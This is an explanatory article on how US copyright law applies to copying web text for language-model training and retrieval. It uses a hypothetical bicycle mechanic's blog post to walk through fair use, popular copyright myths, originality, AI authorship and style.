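# Copyright and the reuse of web text in language-model training: what the law does and does not protect

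## How web text is copied on its way into a language model

Copyright gives an author exclusive legal rights over the original expression in a work, chiefly the rights to copy it, adapt it, distribute it and display it to the public. A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies build these programs from enormous collections of text, much of it taken from the web without the writers' permission, and courts have not settled whether copyright law allows this. Dozens of lawsuits on the question are under way in the United States. Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners, counted eight new ones in a single month in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

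Using a web page in a language model involves several separate acts. Software downloads the page, extracts the text, stores it, converts it into numbers and uses the numbers to adjust the model. Months later, a different program may download the page again to answer a user's question. Most of these acts make a copy in the legal sense, and a defence that excuses one act can fail for the next.

An invented example will help distinguish them. A bicycle mechanic writes a 600-word post on a personal blog about how to repair a gear hub. Weeks later, the mechanic answers a question on a cycling forum by pasting in three paragraphs of the post. Anyone with a browser can read both pages. The mechanic wrote the text and owns the copyright, and nobody has asked for permission to use it.

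### What the owner controls

In the United States the owner's rights come from section 106 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*. Only the owner may do the following with a written work, or authorise someone else to do it:

- reproduce it in copies;
- prepare derivative works, meaning new works based on it, such as translations and abridgements;
- distribute copies to the public;
- perform it publicly;
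- display it publicly.

(A sixth right concerns only the digital transmission of sound recordings.)

Infringement means doing any of these things without the owner's permission (a licence) or a legal exception. Violating one right is enough. The 1976 House report on the Copyright Act gives the example of a printer who infringes by making copies without selling any. The copy need not be complete or exact. Copying a substantial part or making an imitation can also infringe, provided that the copier takes the author's expression and not merely the ideas. An owner who sues must prove ownership of a valid copyright and the copying of original parts of the work.

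Reading is not on the list, so anyone may read the hub post, learn from it and fix a hub without infringing any of the mechanic's rights. Reading the post aloud counts as performance, but it infringes only if done in public.

Before a program can do anything with the hub post, it must hold the words in memory or on a disk, and a stored file is a copy. A human reader's browser copies the page too, but someone who puts a page on the open web can hardly object to the copying needed to show it. A copy in the legal sense must last for "more than transitory duration", and the House committee treated merely showing images on a screen as display, which is a separate right. In 1993 an appeals court held that software loaded into a computer's working memory was a copy because it stayed there long enough for a technician to diagnose faults. In 2008 another appeals court found no copy where a television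 stream passed through a buffer and no piece of it stayed longer than 1.2 seconds. Both cases appear in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a study of AI training from May 2025.

### The four factors of fair use

A developer without a licence needs an exception. The European Union and some other jurisdictions have one for automated analysis of text. In the United States the argument runs mostly through fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed uses, and section 107 of the same title of the U.S. Code has four factors for a court to consider:

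1. The purpose and character of the use. Did the copier have a different purpose from the author's (a "transformative" use), or much the same one? Was the use commercial?
2. The nature of the work. Copying a factual or practical text is easier to excuse than copying a poem.
3. The amount. How much of the work did the copier take, and how important was that part?
4. The effect on the market. Does the use harm sales of the work, or its value?

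A court weighs the four fair use factors together on the facts of the case, without a formula, and the party that copied has to prove the defence. The House committee thought a general definition of fair use was impossible and did not want to freeze the doctrine in the statute during a period of rapid technological change.

For the hub post, the second factor weighs against the mechanic, since repair instructions are practical and mostly factual. The third weighs in the mechanic's favour, because developers generally take whole posts. The first and fourth depend on what the copier does with the text, so nobody can assess them without knowing the use. Judges have ruled on AI training only a few times. In the first three decisions, which Ohio State University Libraries reviewed, one judge rejected the defence and two accepted it at least in part.

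### From the page to the dataset

The U.S. Copyright Office study is the fullest official account of the steps that follow, but the office released it as a "pre-publication version". The administration promptly tried to remove Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office. No final version had come out by June 30, 2026, when the Supreme Court left in place an order that kept Perlmutter in the job. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026), even a final version would not bind any court, though it could carry persuasive weight. The study's description of the technology is less contentious than its views on fair use.

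Collection begins with a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically and saves what it finds. Many developers skip this step and start from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages gathered over 17 years. Scraped text of this kind made up 82 percent of the training mix, by weight, for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Developers often call such material "publicly available", which may mean only that the file was on the internet and, as the office points out, is not the same as authorised.

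Suppose a crawler saves the mechanic's full blog post in March, then saves the forum thread that repeats three of its paragraphs in April. Each saved file is a reproduction.

Raw web pages make poor training material, so developers filter and clean them. Filtering discards whole documents, such as spam, error pages and duplicates. Cleaning removes the parts of a document with little training value, such as "next" buttons, "Read more" prompts and counts of likes. Cleaning sometimes also removes the author's name or the copyright notice, which may breach section 1202, a separate rule against removing information that identifies a work's owner. Probably little of the blog page survives beyond the 600 words of instruction. A filter for duplicates might drop the forum version, or it might miss it because the three paragraphs sit among other people's replies.

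Compilers then merge many collections into one. The Pile, a dataset used to train several language models, samples from 22 subsets. Its makers drew more heavily on sources they thought valuable, so some documents appear more than once, and this repetition makes a model more likely to memorise them.

Collection is the legally clearest stage. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, developers copy works when they download them, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats, or produce modified or filtered versions. Abridging or rewriting the texts may also involve the right to prepare derivative works. Deleting the dataset afterwards does not undo the copying. Most of the companies, authors and scholars who commented to the office agreed, or did not dispute, that collection involves the reproduction right. They disagree about whether fair use excuses the copying.

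### From the dataset to the weights

A model works on numbers, so software first converts the text into tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At the usual rate for English, the hub post becomes about 800 tokens. Encoding the words as numbers still produces a copy, just as saving a photograph as a JPEG does.

Training then works through the text one token at a time. Say the post contains the sentence "Count the pawl springs before you lift out the planet cage." Given "Count the pawl", the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software compares these probabilities with the word the mechanic wrote, "springs", and slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that "springs" becomes a little more likely in that position. It does the same for each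 later token and for a vast number of other documents. The aim is a general model of language, and a single post ordinarily has only a slight effect on the weights.

The U.S. Copyright Office found up to three kinds of copying at this stage. One is copying the dataset to fast storage, because training from anywhere else would be too slow. Another is temporarily holding whole works or large portions of them in memory, in batches, during training. How long these copies last depends on the hardware and software. Some may be too brief to count as copies under the law, though that may not matter much when developers also make so many durable ones. The portions can be much larger now than in early models. The first GPT model took in at most 512 tokens at a time, which would have split the hub post in two, while Meta's Llama 4 models can take in a million or more.

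The third kind, the disputed one, is the copies of some training texts that the finished weights may contain. The office holds that whether they do depends on whether the particular model has retained substantial protected expression from the particular work. If it has, anyone who copies the weights may be infringing, including a company that had no part in the training.

A judge described much the same sequence for books in the *Order on Fair Use*, issued in June 2025 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Three authors had sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had built a library of books, buying and scanning some and downloading millions from pirate sites. According to the law firm Finnegan's reading of the order, the company copied each book it selected for training in four ways. It made a working copy from the library, then a cleaned copy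 without text such as headers and page numbers, then a tokenised copy, which it copied repeatedly during training. The fourth was a "compressed" copy inside each trained model, which the judge assumed existed for the purposes of the decision. The plaintiffs sued over the copying of their books and did not allege that Claude had given infringing text to users, according to the case summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*.

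### From the weights to an answer

Once training ends, the model no longer needs the dataset. When someone asks how to repair a gear hub, the model calculates probabilities for the first token of a reply, and the surrounding system picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness. This repeats until the reply is complete. A reply that explains the repair in other words has probably taken nothing that belongs to the mechanic. If it repeats the mechanic's own paragraphs, or something very close to them, the U.S. Copyright Office thinks it likely infringes the reproduction right. Generating a reply is the only stage that may not make a copy, and someone has to compare the two texts to find out whether it did.

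Training is only one way the post can reach an answer. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes text that sets a model's parameters during training from text that a system gives the model as context when it responds. The second route is called retrieval, or "retrieval-augmented generation", and it has two common designs. In one, the developer copies documents into a database ahead of time and the system searches it. The researchers who coined the term downloaded Wikipedia and cut it into 100-word chunks. In the other, the system searches the web when the user asks a question. If a user asks Claude which show won a particular Emmy award, for example, the model can write several search queries, a search engine runs them, and the system gives the model the full text of the top results.

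Both designs make copies. With live retrieval, the copy may last only briefly, but many chat products keep a conversation history that can include the fetched page. Each time a system fetches the mechanic's post, it makes a new copy, perhaps years after any training run, and the system may belong to a company whose model never trained on the post.

### Why each copy needs its own judgment

Whether AI companies may use the hub post has to be asked separately for each use, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. The case involved a screenprint that Andy Warhol made from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. Decades later, Warhol's foundation licensed the print to a magazine. The Court examined that licence and left aside the making of the print. Justice Gorsuch added that hanging the same image in a non-profit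 museum might well be fair use.

For language models, this means that initial training, later rounds of training and retrieval may each get a different answer. Many commenters told the U.S. Copyright Office this, and it agreed. Rightsify, a company that commented on the study, argued instead that only the end purpose should count, because developers assemble training sets in order to build commercial models. The objection has some merit, because nobody compiles a dataset for its own sake, and a court that looked at the download in isolation would find a complete copy with no purpose of its own. The office partly accepted it, saying that each act of copying should be identified separately but judged in the context of the overall use. An appeals court had already taken this approach in 2015, when it upheld Google's scanning of library books because the scans made a search tool possible.

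Separating the steps also matters because different organisations often carry them out. One may run the crawler, another compile the dataset, a third train the model, a fourth download the finished weights and a fifth operate the search tool that fetches the page live. The mechanic could have a good claim against one of them and none against another over the same 600 words.

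## What people believe about copyright in online posts

People who reuse a post, or object when someone else does, tend to rely on simpler rules than the law's. The common ones are listed below, each with a short legal answer and the section that explains it. Some are partly right, which helps explain why people still believe them.

| Belief | Legal answer | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Anything online is in the public domain. | Wrong. Posting a text gives up no copyright, though anyone may use its facts and ideas. | What copyright protects in a post, and what it leaves free |
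| A text without a © notice has no copyright. | Wrong for anything written today. Some older American works did lose protection this way. | What copyright protects in a post, and what it leaves free |
| An author must register a text to own the copyright. | Wrong, though registration matters in a United States lawsuit. | Who can sue, and for how much |
| Giving credit makes copying lawful. | Wrong on its own. Some open licences do allow copying in return for credit. | Permission: platform terms, open licences and implied consent |
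| Anyone may copy if no money changes hands. | Partly right. It helps a fair use defence but does not decide it. | Quoting, summarising and adapting: people and models |
| A certain number of words is safe to copy. | Wrong. United States law sets no number, though a short extract is easier to defend. | Quoting, summarising and adapting: people and models |
| The platform owns what its users post. | Usually wrong. Users keep the copyright but give the platform a broad licence. | Permission: platform terms, open licences and implied consent |
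| Posting an objection binds the platform. | Wrong for a status update. Some formal objections and machine-readable signals do have legal force, mainly in Europe. | Refusal: robots.txt, opt-out signals and access barriers |
| Training AI on a post is always theft. | Partly right at most. Training copies the post, but fair use may excuse the copying. | Court rulings on training as fair use |
| Machines may use anything public. | Wrong as a general rule. Fair use, or a foreign exception for automated analysis, may cover a particular use. | Court rulings on training as fair use; The law outside the United States |

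### Myths from Usenet

Before most websites existed, people argued about several of these beliefs on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Brad Templeton, the publisher of an electronic newspaper, wrote an early catalogue of them, *10 Big Myths about copyright explained*, in 1994 and last revised it in 2008. The essay opens with three myths that are still common: that a text without a notice has no copyright, that copying is no violation if the copier doesn't charge for it, and that anything on Usenet is in the public domain. Templeton answered the last by saying that a modern work enters the public domain only if its owner explicitly puts it there.

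Templeton only indirectly addresses the belief that copying below a certain number of words is safe, under the myth "My posting was just fair use!" His counterexample is a magazine that lost its fair use defence after copying about 300 words from Gerald Ford's 200,000-word memoir, because those words explained why Ford had pardoned Nixon.

Credit is not one of the fair use factors. Templeton writes that fair use is "almost always attributed", which reasonably describes good practice but could easily mislead someone looking for a rule.

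Templeton also noted that some Usenet users thought posting a message gave everyone permission to copy it within wide bounds, a point of dispute that has since become important. Templeton replied that any such permission would cover only "the sort of copying one might expect" from posting there. Some readers of the essay made the opposite mistake of concluding that they could never reproduce anything, and Templeton added this as an eleventh myth.

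The essay may also help explain why the myths last. Templeton pointed out that an ordinary posting has no commercial value, so its author could not recover actual damages and would rarely sue. Someone who copies a post in the mistaken belief that it is legal will probably never learn otherwise.

### What people tell each other on forums

Templeton wrote from experience, while *Understanding Copyright Law in Online Creative Communities* (Fiesler, Feuston and Bruckman, 2015) draws on forum discussions. In spring 2013 the researchers gathered public posts from eight forums for people who make art, music, videos and fiction, often out of other people's work. They searched for words such as "permission", "steal" and "lawyer", then randomly sampled at most 50 discussions per site until they had 339 that were actually about copyright.

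The most common posts asked a question, typically whether a project would get the poster into trouble. Other members usually answered, with great confidence but no legal credentials. They said a project was not allowed more often than they said it was, and in several cases nobody mentioned fair use although it very likely applied. Many artists who wanted to protect their own work wrongly thought they had to do something, such as register with the Copyright Office, before they had any rights.

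Some communities also enforced rules stricter than the law. The moderators of one fan fiction site proposed that members ask permission before writing a story that built on another member's story. If the original author didn't reply within two weeks, the writer could go ahead but still had to give credit. Some members thought this was too lenient, although the law requires no permission for fair use.

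Fiesler and colleagues sampled only discussions of copyright, so their study cannot show how common any belief is among people who never raise the subject. It does show that people both overestimate and underestimate copyright protection. An earlier interview study of remix and fan creators, summarised by Georgia Tech, found that unclear law could hold people back more than technical difficulty did.

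### The belief that credit is enough

The belief about credit has the best survey evidence. *Intellectual Property Law's Plagiarism Fallacy* (Mandel, Fast and Olson, 2015) reports three studies of American adults on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Researchers first asked 50 people whether copying someone else's creative product is acceptable, and why. Seventy-eight percent said it was not. The same share gave a moral or ethical reason for their answer, and only 6 percent mentioned the law. Several respondents equated copying with theft, by which they meant taking credit for another person's work.

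The next study asked 116 people to rank four possible reasons for having intellectual property law:

| Reason | Ranked first |
|---|---|
| Preventing plagiarism | 37.1% |
| Giving people an incentive to create | 25.9% |
| Protecting a natural right to the fruits of one's work | 25.9% |
| Protecting self-expression | 11.2% |

American lawmakers and courts mostly justify copyright as an incentive to create. The popular belief that it mainly exists to prevent plagiarism is odd, since United States law gives authors almost no right to credit.

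In the largest study, 443 people read short stories in which one person copies from another. Some stories involved books, music or paintings, and others involved patented inventions. Participants rated the copying from 1 (definitely not allowed) to 6 (definitely allowed), then rated it again assuming that the copier gave credit, made no money, had an educational purpose or had permission. The researchers asked some participants what the law *should* allow, and 62 percent of these participants' answers favoured the copying when the copier gave credit.

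The story closest to the mechanic's case is about a novelist who copies several passages from another novel and edits them lightly. Only 20 percent of participants would allow this. The share was 57.5 percent if the novelist gave credit and 45 percent if the novelist made no money. Only about 40 people judged each version of a story, so these percentages are rough.

Mechanical Turk workers are younger and more liberal than Americans in general, so the same team repeated the work in May 2016 with 506 adults whom a recruitment company had chosen to match the national population. Fast, Olson and Mandel (2017) reported in *Intuitive intellectual property law* that 39 percent ranked plagiarism first. Depending on the story, 48 to 58 percent would allow the copying without credit, and 62 to 73 percent would allow it with credit.

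These results are strong evidence that Americans think credit should excuse copying, but weaker evidence that they think it makes copying legal, which is how the results are often read. Fast and colleagues asked participants for their personal opinions, regardless of the law. Mandel and colleagues asked half of their participants what the law actually allows, and those answers were more cautious. When credit was given, ratings averaged 3.95 on the six-point scale for copying part of a work and 3.32 for copying a whole work, just below the midpoint of 3.5.

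In 2015 Mandel and colleagues found over a million YouTube videos with "no copyright intended" or a similar phrase, and by January 2017 Fast and colleagues counted over six million. Many of these videos contained other people's material, and the uploaders apparently hoped that disclaiming ownership would protect them. Some may have just copied the phrase from other videos.

Both surveys included a ten-question quiz on intellectual property law with four options per question, so guessing would score 2.5 on average. The median in the 2015 study was 4, and the mean in the later one was 3.29. In the 2015 study, people who scored higher gave less weight to credit, which suggests that a little legal knowledge corrects the belief. Fast and colleagues looked for the same pattern and did not find it.

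Neither survey asked how many words can safely be copied, and both predate AI chatbots, but they suggest how people might react to AI training. If people care most about credit, a model that passes on the mechanic's advice without naming the mechanic will bother them even if it copies none of the wording.

### The "Goodbye Meta AI" notice

In September 2024 a notice beginning "Goodbye Meta AI" spread through Instagram, Facebook and Threads, all owned by Meta. People who shared it declared that Meta had no permission to use their personal data, profile information or photos. According to the notice, Meta would treat anyone who failed to post it "at least once" as having agreed. Time reported more than 500,000 shares, and the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline more than 600,000. Lead Stories, a fact-checking organisation that works with Meta, traced the notice to a Facebook post of September 1.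 It spread widely late in the month, when celebrities including the actor James McAvoy shared it.

The notice was a new version of an old one. In November 2012 Facebook users declared that their copyright attached to their photos, comics and other content under the "Berner Convention", according to SiliconANGLE's *Users Hoaxed into Believing Facebook Copyright Statement* (2012). Copyright arises automatically under the treaty, which is actually called the Berne Convention, so the users were claiming rights they already had. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons examined a longer version that also invoked the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, and contained the same "at least once" warning. The notice went viral again in September 2015, when Fortune (2015) called it nonsense. Above the Law (2019) was still debunking it four years later.

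The 2012 version reflected a fear that Facebook owned its users' photos. Facebook spokesman Andrew Noyes replied that "we do not own them" and explained that users give the company permission to use and share what they post, Good Morning America reported. Users who have accepted those terms cannot change them by posting a statement on the platform. In 2024, a Meta spokesperson similarly said that sharing the notice "does not count as a valid form of objection".

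The people who shared the 2024 notice were right about the underlying facts, but posting it was the wrong remedy. Meta did train its models on public posts, and it had not notified users in the United States, India and Australia of any change. Users' posts remained available if they did nothing.

Users in the European Union and the United Kingdom had a working way to object to Meta's use of their posts for AI training, through a form in their account settings. *Sharing the viral 'Goodbye Meta AI' post won't protect your data* (El Atillah, 2024) quoted Meta's promise to honour every European objection that arrived before training began. This right comes from data protection law, not copyright. Even a proper objection can fail if it is too broad. Meta's general help page on objections gives the example of a user who objects to "everything Meta processes about me", which names no specific purpose.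 Users elsewhere could reduce the risk of their posts being used by making their accounts private.

Not everyone who shared the notice believed it. Sharing takes a few seconds, and plenty of people probably did it just in case.

### The "freeware" remark

Three months earlier, at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made nearly the opposite mistake. An interviewer asked him whether AI companies had in effect stolen the world's intellectual property, and he said no. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), he argued that under a "social contract" dating from the 1990s, copying from the open web is fair use and anyone may reproduce or rework what they find there. He called such content "freeware". Windows Central's *Ever put content on the web?* reported that he put sites that explicitly forbid scraping for any purpose other than search indexing in "a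 separate category".

Complete Music Update's *Online content is 'freeware' and anyone can copy anything* (2024) pointed out that copyright law does not work this way. The remark also conflates freeware, fair use and a social contract, which are at odds with each other. Freeware is software that its owner lets people use without paying, so it depends on the owner's permission. Fair use needs no permission, but a court may reject a claim of it. A social contract is a custom, which has legal weight mainly as evidence that the owner silently agreed.

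There is some truth in the belief that public posts are free to copy, because people who put pages on the open web accept some copying, for instance by browsers and search engines. Templeton's old reply to the same argument about Usenet still applies. The mechanic who pasted three paragraphs into a cycling forum surely expected other cyclists to read and quote them, but it is much harder to argue that the mechanic expected a company to train a commercial model on them.

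Suleyman was also describing what people in general had understood, but the surveys offer little support for his description. Most of the 50 people in the first study by Mandel and colleagues thought copying was unacceptable, though the question did not mention the web.

The interviewer's word, "stolen", is legally imprecise, since infringement is a separate wrong from theft and a fair use is neither. People also mean different things by it. Entertainment companies have campaigned for years with slogans such as "infringement is theft", with little visible effect, and Mandel and colleagues suspect that much of the public hears only a warning against plagiarism. Someone who calls AI training theft may be angry that a company copied a post without asking, that it paid nothing, or that its chatbot gives the mechanic's advice without naming the mechanic. American copyright law addresses complaints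 about permission and payment, but it gives a writer almost no right to be named.

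## What copyright protects in a post, and what it leaves free

The mechanic's copyright began when the draft was saved, before anyone else saw the post. United States copyright covers original works "fixed in any tangible medium of expression" (17 U.S.C. § 102), and a draft saved on a laptop is fixed just as ink on paper is. If the mechanic had only explained the repair aloud to a customer, with nobody recording, federal copyright would not protect the explanation. Other countries may protect unrecorded speech, because the Berne Convention lets each member decide whether to require fixation.

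Article 5 of the *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* forbids countries to make protection depend on any formality, such as registration or a copyright notice. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which administers the treaty, calls this "automatic" protection in its *Summary of the Berne Convention* and adds that the principle also binds members of the World Trade Organization that never joined the convention. The ban applies only to works from abroad, because each country sets its own rules for works that originate there. The United States can therefore still require American authors to register before they sue, though they own the copyright without registration or a notice.

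The belief that a text needs a © notice was once roughly correct in the United States, which joined the treaty only in 1989. Until March of that year, an author who published without a notice could lose the copyright altogether. No web page is old enough to have met that fate, though a magazine article from the 1960s that someone later typed up and posted may be. (Usenet messages from the 1980s are old enough too, if posting them counted as publication.)

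American copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's section on duration. If the mechanic died in 2060, the copyright in the post would last until the end of 2130. The term may be different for someone who posts only under a username. Notes to the U.S. Code define a work as pseudonymous if it identifies the author "under a fictitious name". Copyright in such a work ends 95 years after publication or 120 years after creation, whichever comes first, so a post published in 2026 would stay protected until the end of 2121. The author can switch to the ordinary term by recording their real name with the Copyright Office.

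The treaty's minimum term is shorter, at 50 years after the author's death, or 50 years after publication for most anonymous and pseudonymous works. The web opened to the public in 1991, so even under that minimum, no copyright in text written for it will expire before the end of 2041.

### How original a text has to be

The leading American decision on originality is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in northwest Kansas, refused to license its phone book listings to Feist, which published a directory for a much larger area. Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 matched Rural's exactly, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The copying was clear, but Rural lost because the Court found nothing original in an alphabetical list of names,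 towns and telephone numbers.

To be original, a work must come from its author rather than be copied, and must show at least a little creativity. The Court said that "even a slight amount will suffice". The work need not be new. If two poets who knew nothing of each other composed identical poems, each would have a copyright. Almost any 600-word post is original by this standard. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court found in September 2026 that Westlaw headnotes, which are short case summaries, also meet it.

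Effort alone does not earn copyright protection. Some lower courts had protected collections of facts as a reward for the labour of gathering them, but the Supreme Court rejected this "sweat of the brow" theory. If the mechanic spent a month of evenings with a torque wrench, working out how tight each nut on an old hub should be, anyone may still take the resulting figures. The Court conceded that this may seem unfair, but held that copyright exists mainly to promote knowledge, which it does by protecting authors' expression while encouraging others to build on the information.

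### Marking up the hub post

Section 102 also lists the main exclusions. Copyright in a work does not extend to any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle or discovery in it, however original the work is. Copyright does not cover facts either, because the person who finds a fact has not created it. The Berne Convention similarly excludes "news of the day" and miscellaneous facts that are mere press information.

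Repair instructions are similar to recipes, which the U.S. Copyright Office addresses in *Works Not Protected by Copyright*. Its example is an applicant trying to register a caesar salad dressing recipe with 11 ingredients and 22 words of directions. The office would refuse because the ingredient list is uncopyrightable and the directions contain too little creative writing. A recipe that creatively explains how or why to do something may qualify, but the registration would cover only the explanation, leaving the dish and the process free to use.

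The hub post divides up in the same way:

| Part of the post | Example | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Rebuilding a Three-Speed Hub" | Free |
| Repair steps | Remove the left-hand cone, lift out the planet cage, clean, grease, reassemble | Free, as a method |
| Torque figure | 30 newton metres for the axle nuts | Free, as a fact |
| Plain instruction | "Count the pawl springs before you lift out the planet cage." | Almost certainly free |
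| Anecdote | "I opened my first hub on my mother's good tablecloth, and the springs left like startled crickets." | Wording protected; the incident itself is a fact |
| Arrangement | Faults grouped by the noise the hub makes | Possibly protected, if the grouping was the mechanic's own creative choice |

The post's arrangement is the hardest part to classify as protected or free. A hub comes apart in a certain order, which the mechanic did not invent, so that order is free. Grouping faults by noise is more of a choice, but someone could argue that it is a system of diagnosis and therefore also free.

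In infringement cases, American courts commonly set aside the unprotected parts of a work and compare what remains. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) describes the strength of protection as a spectrum. Where little protected expression remains, copyright is "thin" and stops only literal or nearly identical copying. A novel with developed characters has "thick" protection, and a thoroughly reworded version can still infringe if it keeps the characters, their relationships and the structure of the plot. Most of the hub post has thin protection. The tablecloth story has slightly thicker protection, and a short story on the same blog would have much thicker protection.

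Filtering also depends on when the alleged copying took place, because wording or structure that was once an author's own can become standard in a field and lose protection. Lawyers call such stock elements *scènes à faire*, "scenes that must be done". In a repair guide, they might include the advice to lay the parts out in order on a clean rag.

### Merger and short phrases

"Count the pawl springs before you lift out the planet cage" is the mechanic's own sentence, but there are few other ways to give that advice. A writer could reorder it ("Before removing the planet cage, count the pawl springs") or swap a verb. A copyright in the sentence would in practice be a copyright in the advice. When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, courts say that idea and expression have merged, and they refuse to protect the expression or protect it only against exact copying. In 1967 a federal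 appeals court used this reasoning to let Procter & Gamble keep a contest rule that closely followed someone else's.

Merger is a stronger argument for copying a single sentence than for copying a whole text. Thousands of writers could explain a hub repair in 600 words without producing the mechanic's post, so the doctrine gives little help to somebody who pastes all of it. Merger also fails where the writer had real choices. A developer that trained a legal search tool on material drawn from Westlaw headnotes argued merger and *scènes à faire*, and the trial judge quickly dismissed both arguments, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*.

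Under a related rule, copyright does not protect names, titles, slogans and other short phrases, even when they are clever or novel. The regulation, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Material not subject to copyright*, sets no word limit for short phrases. A forum reply such as "Try a 15 mm spanner" is unprotected because it is short and states a method in almost the only way possible.

Copyright protects a tweet only if its wording is creative enough. "Finally fixed the hub, only took four hours" almost certainly is not, but a four-line poem about the hub probably is, even at thirty words. Jokes fall somewhere between. In 2017 a federal judge in California considered a freelance writer's claim that Conan O'Brien's television show had taken jokes from the writer's blog and Twitter feed. The judge thought the jokes qualified for copyright but had only thin protection, so the writer had to show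 virtually identical copying. Many protected tweets probably have similarly thin protection, so reposting one word for word is copying, but making the same joke in other words is not infringement.

### What another writer may take, and what a model may learn

A rival blogger may read and follow the hub post, then publish a competing guide with the same steps in the same order and the same torque figures. The rival may also report that the mechanic once lost some springs on a tablecloth. The Supreme Court distinguished facts from expression in a case over Gerald Ford's memoir, where others could take the historical facts but not Ford's own descriptions of public figures. The rival should leave out the mechanic's reference to crickets, and should not copy the post sentence by sentence with a few words changed, since that would keep most of the mechanic's expression.

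Much of what a language model could usefully learn from the post is just as free. Training on it might make the model slightly more likely to put the springs before the planet cage (a method), to give 30 newton metres for the axle nuts (a fact), or to number the steps in a repair guide (a convention).

The mechanic's rival learned the facts by reading the post, which needs no permission, but the model's developer copied the whole post, including its wording. The fact that anyone may use the facts does not by itself excuse the copying. Developers sometimes reply that they wanted only the unprotected part. This is a serious argument for fair use, particularly for practical writing, but it doesn't show that no protected text was copied. It is also weaker than it sounds, because a model learns to write fluently from how people phrase things as well as from the facts they report, and an author's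 protected expression is in the phrasing.

### Text that no human wrote

Some posts have no copyright in the United States because no person wrote them. The main authority is *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register a picture, naming a program called the Creativity Machine as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and the court agreed, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author.

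The judges relied mainly on the statute's wording. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and a transfer needs the owner's signature. Machines have no life, family or signature, and wherever the Act mentions machines it treats them as tools. The court added that an author need not have children or a signature, only that the provisions together make sense for humans. It also relied on history. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, before Congress passed the present Act. A commission that Congress set up in 1974 later compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, capable only of doing what a person directs. The court used this comparison as evidence of what "author" meant in 1976, though it describes modern language models poorly.

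Thaler argued that the rule would discourage creative work. The court answered that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and it left Congress and the Copyright Office to decide how to treat any future machines that do.

The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse it. The Court could still take up human authorship in a later case, according to *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

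Thaler had described the picture as made autonomously by a machine, so the case did not settle how much a person must contribute. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) gives the fullest official answer. Using AI to assist human creativity does not affect protection, and people keep the copyright in whatever they wrote themselves, even when it is mixed with machine-made text. Prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the wording to be its author, though the office based this conclusion on the technology generally available at the time. By April 2026 the office had issued more than 6,000 registrations for works that include AI-generated material, according to Schliep (2026), *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*.

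A mechanic who writes a post about hub repair and has a chatbot correct the spelling still owns the copyright. If the mechanic instead types "write me a funny post about hub repair" and publishes the reply, they probably own the copyright only in any changes they made that are creative enough to count as writing.

The artist Jason Allen is challenging the Copyright Office's view of prompts in a federal court in Colorado. He used the image generator Midjourney extensively to make a prize-winning picture, then applied to register it without mentioning the AI. The office refused and, in January 2026, asked the court to uphold the refusal. The case was still undecided in July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described Allen's arguments.

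If a company has a chatbot write five hundred repair guides and publishes them unedited, copyright in the United States does not stop a competitor from republishing their text or a developer from training on it. But the mechanic still owns the tablecloth sentence if one of the guides reproduces it.

As machine-written text spreads, more of the web will be free to copy in the United States, but nobody can reliably tell which part. Human authors don't have to put a copyright notice on their work, so a missing notice doesn't show that a text is unprotected. Anyone who copies a page on the assumption that a chatbot wrote it risks infringing, because a person can infringe without knowing that a text is protected. The uncertainty can hurt authors too. A defendant may now ask which sentences the owner wrote, so authors have reason to keep their drafts.

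### Style

The mechanic's blog has a recognisable style, with short commands, gruff jokes and frequent comparisons of small parts to insects. A user could ask a chatbot for a guide to brake cables in that style, and the mechanic would have no copyright claim over the guide if it reused none of the blog's protected wording. Copyright protects particular works. A style is a way of making works, so a right in it would give the mechanic control over guides that the mechanic never wrote.

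Anyone who sues over an imitation must therefore point to protected expression in a particular work. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to derive book covers from the artist's work. The artist had not shown substantial similarity between the art and the covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

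Imitating a style can carry legal risk. A model asked for a story in the style of a living novelist may reproduce that novelist's characters, which copyright strongly protects. An imitation of a repair blog is much less likely to reproduce protected material.

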